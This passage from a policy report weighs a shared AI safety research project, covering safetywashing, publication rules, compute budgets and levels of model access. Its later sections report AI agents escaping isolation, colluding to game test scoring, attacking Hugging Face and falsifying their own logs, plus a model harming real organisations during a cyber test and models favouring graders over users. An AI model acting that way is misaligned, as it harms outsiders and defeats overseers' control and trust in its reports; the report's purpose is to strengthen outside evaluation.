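Successful research by a shared project could also do harm if the results are dual-use, meaning that they help make AI safer but also help someone build a more capable or more dangerous system. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer when some people use it, but more valuable to anyone who does. Some critics suspect that much safety research is capability research presented as safety work.

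Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Safetywashing* using benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. They ran 26 chat models through 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined each model's results into one capability score. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and they called anything below 40% low.

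| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
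| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

On the first four benchmarks, a company could raise its safety score just by training a better model. Ren and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". On the last two, more capable models behaved worse. The choice of measure also mattered. Of two measures of how well models judge their own confidence, one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test and the other only 20.1%.

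These correlations show that capability raises some safety scores, but not that safety research raises capability, which the dual-use objection depends on. The difference matters for what a shared project funds and publishes. Working on a benchmark that merely follows capability would waste money, because developers will make that progress anyway. If a safety method makes models more capable, publishing it could speed up the race that the project was meant to make safer.

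Later studies suggest the relationship is less uniform. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. One score from BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. Companies often report that score as their only measure of bias.

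Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models. The benchmark's main score correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1), but a model's rate of correctly clearing harmless records did not (0.16). In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to do worse (−0.44). The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the sample was small. Small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models, but it disappeared among 18.

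The review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary signs in several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. A second review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict. So safety is at least partly a separate goal, and a research programme labelled "safety" may not pursue it. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. A shared project could make this a condition of funding, and the same check would help a regulator enforce a legal minimum.

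### Misuse, leaks and rules for publishing

Some safety methods can be misused even if they don't make a model more capable. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are building tools for censors. The same training that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can stop it from discussing a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They do not want alignment research to stop, but they want researchers to consider who else might use it.

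*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a related argument about catastrophic risk. A technique that gives people precise control over a powerful model makes the model less likely to act against everyone's wishes, but also more likely to carry out a malicious owner's instructions. Whether a particular method increases the risk of misuse is an empirical question. The paper proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of that risk, and suggests looking at methods that limit the damage a model can do without making it obey in every detail.

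Critics would worry more about an international project than about a single university, because its members might include governments that want to use these methods to control their own people. Excluding those governments would do little to limit their access to methods that developers have already published, but would do more to limit their access to unpublished results and the models themselves.

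A leak of model weights would be the worst outcome. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that releasing weights openly is irreversible because users can remove the safeguards, train the model further for harmful purposes and ignore any later correction. The same would be true after a theft. A project that held models from several developers would be an unusually attractive target, and each visiting scientist with full access would add to the risk. Ho and colleagues add internal review to the restricted membership and compartments described earlier, while Seger and colleagues favour controlled access for particular research purposes. These measures should reduce the danger, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the project's findings, and such checks are a large part of the reason for having the project.

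The Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, took the opposite approach. In 1996 the leaders of its laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases, preferably within 24 hours. No laboratory could then hold back data to publish first or seek a patent. The rule also allowed a form of free riding. Celera, a private company that competed to sequence the genome from 1998, used the public data in its own version while restricting access to the data it produced.

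This shows that competing scientists can accept a strict duty to share if they agree to it before they have results to protect. But a stretch of human genome sequence is rarely dangerous in itself, while a working method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous until the developer has fixed the problem. A safety project could therefore adopt a fixed deadline, but one longer than 24 hours. It might publish everything after a set number of weeks unless a reviewer had recorded a specific danger, so that a developer's embarrassment alone would not be enough to delay a finding.

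### Slow and political institutions

Ho and colleagues observed in a 2023 discussion of standards that a frontier model could be outdated and widely available a year later. Plans for large international projects span decades. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed the start of the fusion reactor's operation from 2025 to 2034 and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion, Physics World reported. These dates overstate the delay. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, the 2025 milestone was a brief test at low energy, while the new one requires a much more complete machine. By ITER's own account in *Press conference*, the delay is three years for running the magnets at full energy and four years, from 2035 to 2039, for operation with the fuel mixture meant to produce large amounts of fusion power.

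ITER's total cost is hard to state because members supply much of the machine as finished parts instead of cash. Gizmodo, citing Scientific American, put it at over $22 billion, four times the initial estimates. That figure may be too low, since the European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution alone had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Assembly has gone better since then, and by July 2026 engineers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early (World Nuclear News, 2026, *In pictures*).

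ITER is a poor guide to how long a computing project would take. Its members are building a machine that nobody has built before, from parts made on three continents, and one late part can hold up the rest. A safety project could rent or buy standard chips, start with a few hundred and add more later. ITER is a better guide to the difficulties of political cooperation, because members want work for their own industries and the design has to accommodate that. The cooperation has nevertheless survived political conflict. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reported that Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions.

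CERN shows that governments can run a large laboratory well for a long time. Its founding treaty dates from 1953. Member states pay according to national income, but each has one vote, so a country that pays a fifth of the budget has the same formal say as one that pays less than a hundredth. The council sets policy and the budget, and a director-general runs the laboratory. This keeps most scientific decisions away from diplomats and gives researchers fairly predictable funding.

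CERN's treaty rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. These terms would be hard to reproduce in an AI project. States accepted them for particle physics, which has few immediate military or commercial uses, but they regard frontier AI as strategically important. It would also be hard to persuade the United States, where most of the leading developers are, to accept equal votes like CERN's. One of the plans described earlier gives it 52% of the votes. Projects at CERN can also take a long time. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008.

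Political pressure also affects what a public project studies. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of subsidies, cites Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, who argued that politicians use technology programmes to reward constituents rather than to correct market failures. An AI safety project would be exposed to the same pressure because it would have a site, construction contracts and well-paid jobs to give out.

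SEMATECH's history suggests that a smaller body can change direction faster. Its members all came from one country, and the companies that funded it also used its results. Between 1989 and 1991 it raised its spending on projects with equipment makers from under $30 million to about $130 million a year, more than half its budget. But three members then left, complaining that it had abandoned its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips. A shared safety project would have to change direction at least as often, because each new generation of models can make an agreed research plan obsolete.

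The best reply to this objection is to limit what the members decide together. They could agree on a multi-year budget and on rules for security and publication, and leave the choice of experiments to a scientific director. Ho and colleagues suggest, again for standards, that small groups of countries deal with urgent risks first, with broader membership later where long-term agreement matters. A research project could grow in the same order. Even so, according to Flamm and Wang, SEMATECH started slowly in 1988 and 1989, although it already had willing members, a single government and money. A safety project that took as long to start would begin its main work on models that did not exist when its founders signed the agreement.

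## Compute and money: how much a shared project would need

A shared project could avoid some of that delay by renting standard chips instead of building a machine. The number of chips it needs depends on the research, because safety experiments range from less than a dollar's worth of computing time to more than a million dollars' worth.

### What safety researchers use compute for

In the simplest experiments, a researcher gives an existing model questions or tasks and studies its answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on new examples, for instance to see whether a few thousand harmful ones undo its safeguards. Some researchers train test models from scratch, often with a deliberate flaw, so that they know what a detection method should find. Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity while it runs. Many researchers now also direct teams of AI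 agents that write code, start experiments and monitor them.

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every weight. The table assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, both round numbers.

| Experiment | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
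|---|---|---|---|
| Put 1,000 questions to a model with 70 billion weights (2,000 tokens each) | 2.8 × 10^17 | 0.2 | under $1 |
| Fine-tune that model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 3 | $9 |
| Train a test model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 83 | $250 |
| Train a test model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 408,000 | $1.2 million |
| Train a model with 10^27 operations, probably near the scale of recent frontier models | 10^27 | 694 million | $2.1 billion |

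Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the first cost is probably several times too low, but it is small enough that the error hardly matters. A study also needs many runs. Fine-tuning the larger model 1,000 times, with different data and settings, costs about $9,000. A university can afford that, but not several test models of the size in the fourth row. Training just one would occupy the Center for AI Safety's 80 A100s for almost two years.

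Interpretability needs memory more than arithmetic. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, so a researcher needs at least 25 H100s just to load it. Recording a model's activity takes far more space. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 numbers per token, a full record for a billion tokens takes up about 1,300 terabytes.

### An estimate

AI agents are the newest of these expenses and may become the largest. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices the company charges outside customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If a shared project had 200 researchers who each used that much on 250 days a year, it would pay

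200 × 250 × $2,400 = $120 million a year,

before salaries and training runs. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Case | AI use per researcher per day | Researchers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's median, October 2026 | $2,400 | 200 | $120 million |
| The same, with a smaller staff | $2,400 | 50 | $30 million |
| The same, with a larger staff | $2,400 | 500 | $300 million |
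| The same, at half the list price | $1,200 | 200 | $60 million |
| OpenAI's median, August 2026 | $600 | 200 | $30 million |
| OpenAI's heaviest-using tenth, August 2026 | $7,000 | 200 | $350 million |
| OpenAI's top researchers, autumn 2026 | $23,000 | 200 | $1.15 billion |

The August figures come from an earlier OpenAI post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives both as minimums. The highest figure comes from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

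A budget depends on average use, which is higher than the median when a few people use far more than the rest. In August, half of OpenAI's researchers used more than $600 a day and a tenth used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940, about one and a half times the median. If usage followed a lognormal distribution, as incomes roughly do, the average was about $3,800, or six times the median. With the same spread around October's median, 200 researchers would cost at least $190 million and perhaps $750 million. To stay near $120 million, a project would have to limit its heaviest users.

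Any such estimate also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about once a month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Three more doublings would raise the $120 million to $960 million. Twelve would raise it to almost $500 billion, so the trend has to slow. But Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. After a year at that rate, the same work would cost $12–24 million, but only if the project kept using last year's models, and a safety project has good reason to study and use the newest.

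Heavy use of agents doesn't guarantee good research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but that researchers still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Even so, in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff in a hypothetical trade for three months of access to frontier agents. OpenAI counts some managers and infrastructure builders as researchers. Its staff also work mostly on making models better, while a safety team might need fewer agents to write code and more to attack a model or check its answers.

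Suppose each of the 200 researchers costs $400,000 a year, including support staff and offices, for a total of $80 million. That is modest compared with what leading developers pay. Renting 2,000 H100s all year at $3 an hour adds $53 million. They could train the larger test model in eight and a half days and be used for interpretability and fine-tuning the rest of the time. These bring the total budget to about $250 million a year, about the same as the $249 million that the US National Science Foundation's research-computing office spent in fiscal 2025, according to NSF (2026) slides. It is somewhat more than SEMATECH's yearly budget, not adjusted for inflation, and far less than the €35 billion that ICFG wants for a European model-building centre.

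### What exists now

The existing funds are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has had an AI Safety Fund since October 2023, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still lists its size as "$10 million+". At $480,000 a day, $10 million would pay for about 21 days of AI use by 200 researchers. The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 teams chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In 2025, the independent institute that administered the fund announced that it was closing. The Forum has run the fund directly since then and plans to spend what remains on narrow projects.

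The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has grown faster. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and reached £27 million, or about $36 million, in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the increase. Microsoft also contributed, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not give the amount. Other backers include Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The £27 million would cover 75 days of the AI use in the main estimate, though the project spends it on grants of £50,000 to £1 million, many for theoretical work that needs little compute.

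The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The British government promised a second round that summer. Applications have now closed, and on its page *The Alignment Project* the Institute calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", although it expects other academic grants. This funding is too uncertain for a laboratory to hire permanent staff with it.

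Public research computing is larger but serves every science. The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in 2024. It pools machines and services from federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners of the National Science Foundation (NSF). *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators had used NAIRR by September 2026, when the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. The award pays for coordination, a common portal and user support. NAIRR's goals include interpretability and security, as well as faster discovery and a larger AI workforce.

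Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. If that refers to the low-precision arithmetic AI uses, it equals about 3,800 H100s running at their theoretical peak. Europe has larger public machines. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are at least as powerful as H100s, and JUPITER, an EU-backed supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000. So governments already own enough hardware for the 2,000-chip cluster in the estimate. They would have to reserve a share of it for safety research, which would leave less computing time for climate scientists and biologists.

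Developers offer smaller amounts directly to researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, using the company's fine-tuning service. It suggested studying whether fine-tuning can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems more than its skill at attacking them. At the prices in the first table, $50,000 buys more than 5,000 small fine-tuning runs. At OpenAI's median rate of AI use, the same amount lasts one researcher about 21 working days.

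### Money, credits or a cluster

Members can pool money, donate cloud credits, or jointly own a cluster. Money gives researchers the most choice, since they can pay whichever supplier suits the experiment and switch when a better model appears. It also makes them somewhat more independent of donors. OpenAI said its contribution to the Alignment Project would not influence how the project chose grantees, according to Particle News. That assurance is easier to believe when a fund has many donors and could survive losing any one of them. But when a researcher spends the money on a developer's models, the developer can usually see what she runs and set terms of use.

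Pooled money can also be slow to reach researchers. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to its first awards. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the second group of grantees in December 2025. Security is the weakest point, because every funded team works on its own systems. This matters little for theory or experiments on public models, but no developer should send unreleased weights to 60 institutions.

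An experiment can start almost immediately on donated credits because the machines are already running. The credits also cost the donor less than their list price, especially if the chips would otherwise sit idle. The Alignment Project launched with up to £5 million in Amazon credits, according to the UK government, and the NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park gave NAIRR one million H100-hours. At the price assumed here, a million hours is worth $3 million and would train two of the larger test models, with some hours left over.

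The drawback of donated credits is that the donor chooses the machines and decides when to stop giving. Granted AI notes that the NAIRR pilot relied on its partners' goodwill, with nothing promised after January 2026. A project that depended on credits might avoid publishing a result that would embarrass a donor just before a renewal. It may also have to run one developer's model on another's computers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services and build models.

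An owned cluster offers the best protection against both problems. The project can keep it off outside networks, decide who may enter the building, control the record of who copied what, and run experiments that a commercial supplier would forbid. But the project must also handle construction, electricity and repairs. If 2,000 chips cost $40,000 each, including servers and cables, the members pay $80 million before the first experiment, and they may want to replace everything within five years because chips age quickly.

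Owning the machines doesn't guarantee that researchers get time on them quickly. INCITE, which allocates time on three publicly owned American supercomputers, spends four months on peer review. This year it received 143 proposals requesting a total of more than 141 million node-hours (OLCF, 2026). A node-hour is one hour on one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. NAIRR is faster, with a monthly allocation cycle. A safety project could work faster still if it gave each team a standing allowance and reviewed only unusually large requests.

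A mixture makes the most sense. The project could use pooled money for staff and for running commercial models, treat credits as an extra, and reserve a smaller secure cluster for work with borrowed weights. The project could start by renting a dedicated part of a public supercomputer, if the operator could isolate it, and buy its own chips once it knew how much its researchers would use them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

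A developer could also promise a share of its own compute. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI far smarter than people. The company said it would devote 20% of its compute to the effort, Shapira reported that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. This was then by far the largest public commitment of its kind.

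The team lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips even though its total use never came close to the promised 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after the team's two leaders resigned. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

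Part of the trouble was that nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly how much compute it had promised. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz also cited, said the company had not made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. If the total doubled in the first year, 20% of the original compute would be 10% of the new total, and 5% would be 2.5%. A share of 1–2% was therefore around half of what OpenAI had promised on the most generous reading, and a tenth or less on the strictest. OpenAI later described the commitment as one to safety research in general, which made it even harder to check.

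Companies always have another use for the chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. The safety team was therefore competing with colleagues who also needed to run experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments, and within a week the chips devoted to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

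A developer's contribution to a shared project should therefore be a fixed number of hours on a named type of chip, due every quarter. The project should decide how to use those hours and publish how many it received. If the developer needs the chips back, it should pay the project enough to rent the same capacity elsewhere. OpenAI's pledge had none of these terms, and only OpenAI's own employees could have enforced it.

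### What compute cannot buy

With money alone, a project could study the behavior of released models and the inner workings of open-weight ones, but not the inner workings of closed models or anything about unreleased models. The AI Safety Fund, for example, gets its money from companies that own frontier models but supports research only on versions they have already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. OpenAI likewise described its grant to the Alignment Project as support for independent research that people can do outside the frontier labs.

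Free access to the best public models isn't enough either. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. They can see what a model answers, but not how that behaviour developed during training.

Building a comparable model would cost too much. One training run of 10^27 operations, at $2.1 billion, would use up eight years of the $250 million annual budget. The project would also have to pay for preliminary and failed experiments, which may cost more than the final run. It would then own a model that nobody else used, with flaws that might differ from those of models already on the market.

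Access to models would also add security costs. OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. A shared project would need security at least as strict to use a model like that, and the estimate above includes no money for guards, vetting or constant monitoring.

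## Levels of access to a model and the research each permits

A researcher with access to a frontier model may see no more of it than a paying customer does, or may work inside the company with its records and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this range in terms common in the field. Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and studying the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model produced them, such as its written reasoning. White-box access covers the model's weights, architecture and all internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data and the company's own test results, and a researcher can have it without white-box access.

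A shared project would need finer distinctions, so the table divides access into seven levels. An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

| Level of access | What a researcher can do | What stays out of reach | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Measure how a released model behaves for customers | What it could do without safeguards | Outputs that a rival can use to train an imitation |
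| API with safeguards removed | Measure the model's underlying abilities, including dangerous ones | Why the model acts as it does | Dangerous answers, and harm to outsiders if a test gets out of hand |
| Full output probabilities and reasoning text | Estimate how likely a rare answer is; read how a model planned an action | Reasoning that the model does not write down | Facts about the model's design, and better material for an imitation |
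| Fine-tuning | Test whether more training removes safeguards or reveals hidden abilities | What the training changed inside the model | A version of the model trained to do harm |
| White-box access | Find the internal activity behind a behaviour, and alter it | When and why the behaviour arose | The weights, and so the whole model |
| Checkpoints and training data | Trace a behaviour to a stage of training | How the company uses the model and handles warnings | The training method and data |
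| Employee-like access to logs, staff and internal use | Check how the company monitors and uses its models | Whatever the company did not record or agree to show | Business plans, unreleased products and private conversations |

The levels usually build on each other, but a developer can mix them, for example by letting a visitor read training records without giving her access to the weights.

### What each level adds

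With a public API, a project could run the same tests on every developer's released models and repeat them after each update. But if a model refuses to explain how to break into a computer, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer.

Removing the safeguards answers that question, at some risk. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with its cyber safeguards off. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the Institute deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute has since changed its standard practice. OpenAI reports that models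 tested by two of its outside partners also went beyond the limits of a test. Before accepting a model without safeguards, a shared project would therefore need isolated machines and staff able to stop a run.

Good test material can be hard to get even when the developer cooperates. One tester told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws to measure responsibly whether a model can exploit them. A flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

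Access to output probabilities helps researchers estimate how often a model will do something rare. A language model writes one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a dangerous answer is five tokens long and each token has a probability of 10%, the model will give that answer once in 100,000 attempts on average. A researcher who sees only outputs would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, she can calculate the answer's probability from a single pass through the model, though only for wording she has thought of.

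The same probabilities can reveal part of the model's design. In its last step, a typical model uses a fixed table of weights to turn a list of d internal numbers into one score for each possible token. The lists of scores therefore vary in only d independent directions, however many a rival collects. If d is 8,192, slightly more than 8,192 complete lists are enough to reveal it. A developer can prevent this by returning only the few most likely tokens, but that also hides rare answers from the researcher.

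*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) also lists fine-tuning, earlier versions of a model and the base model among the things outside researchers need. The base model is the model before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. A developer can offer both the base model and fine-tuning through an API without handing over weights. If researchers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can fine-tune it briefly on the task and see whether its score jumps. Companies often withdraw old models, although researchers would benefit from studying them after newer ones come out. Keeping them available to a shared project would probably be one of the easier concessions for a developer to make.

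White-box access lets researchers test what causes a model's behavior. Suppose a pattern of internal activity appears whenever a model gives a false answer despite seeming to have the correct information. A researcher can suppress the pattern and run the model again. If the false answers stop, the pattern was probably part of the cause. Someone who sees only the model's text can suspect the same thing but cannot run the experiment.

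Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared. If a developer saved 1,000 of them and the behaviour persisted once learned, a researcher could find where it began with about ten tests, halving the range each time, and then examine the training data used around that point. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they work covertly against their developers, studied OpenAI models at successive stages of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as this training went on, the models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what users had asked for.

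Employee-like access lets a researcher study the company as well as the model. The researcher can check whether the monitoring software covers every internal use, read the alerts and ask engineers how they responded. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to host assessors who get some of this access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### From better interfaces to work inside the company

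Early proposals concentrated on better interfaces. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager wrote a report on structured access for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Structured access lets outsiders study a model under controlled conditions while the developer keeps the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report among the evidence that APIs lacked the depth and flexibility that much outside research needed, partly because companies had designed them for customers.

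A paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that inputs and outputs alone could not support a rigorous audit. Apollo Research contributed to the paper, and its short post about it, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), explains that looking inside a model can help establish why it behaves as it does. For example, two models might both refuse a dangerous request, one because it reliably recognises the danger and the other because the request contains a familiar phrase. Their answers would be identical in that test but might differ in the next.

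Companies were slow to grant such access. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described gray-box and white-box access as highly limited, and developers were free to decide who got it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* concludes that even established outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialised skills but says that internal teams know their systems far better. That is a reason to let outsiders talk to those teams, and by autumn 2026 developers had begun to promise access of that kind. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes these promises but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

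### The Hugging Face incident

The debate gained a concrete case in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models and data. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

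The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring, shared what they found and divided up the work. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the attempt. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand joined in.

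Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and full written reasoning, and they had time with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also turned off the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used to help with the analysis, because the safeguards had interfered with the work. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free API credits, or about $22,000 per person per day if all three were there throughout.

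METR could say something about motives only because it had the reasoning text. Complete records mattered as well. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that exchanged messages but attacked nothing. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then took 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An assessor who receives only records that a company has selected cannot do this check, and so cannot say how common a behaviour is.

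The records were not fully reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had made the log show a different action from the one they took. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

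Other limits came from the agreement with OpenAI. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated that model and withheld it from its own researchers too. The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the work, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledged that, when editing the report, it had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stood by its conclusions. A project with a guaranteed right of access would have less reason to worry about that risk.

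This was only a first step by METR's standard. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects them to take weeks or months.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue against relying on tests of the final checkpoint, the version a company is about to release. Severe risks can arise while the company uses a model internally, and they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that release is "just no longer the important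 barrier for harm".

The dates support Apollo's position. OpenAI says in its technical report that in May agents were already communicating in unexpected ways, and that the model responsible for much of the attack was for internal research only. Tests of products about to go on sale would therefore not have included that model.

Apollo's conclusion about access is harder to establish, because OpenAI's employees already had access. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and the company missed several chances to spot what was happening. An outside assessor might have missed them too, but her only job would have been to look, and she could have warned people outside the team. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it hopes to do outside assessments.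 OpenAI maintains in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so the case is better evidence of how companies handle models internally than of what customers receive.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) makes the argument more precise. It holds that a developer should be able to support four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it:

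- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests found no tendency towards it
- no model attempted it during internal use
- the developer would detect reasoning that led to it

Outsiders with only the finished model can check the second claim and part of the fourth. Checking the first requires training data and records of what training rewarded, and checking the third requires the company's internal logs. The need for these materials is a better argument for deep access than the incident alone, because it would exist even if the attack had never happened.

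### Models that suspect a test

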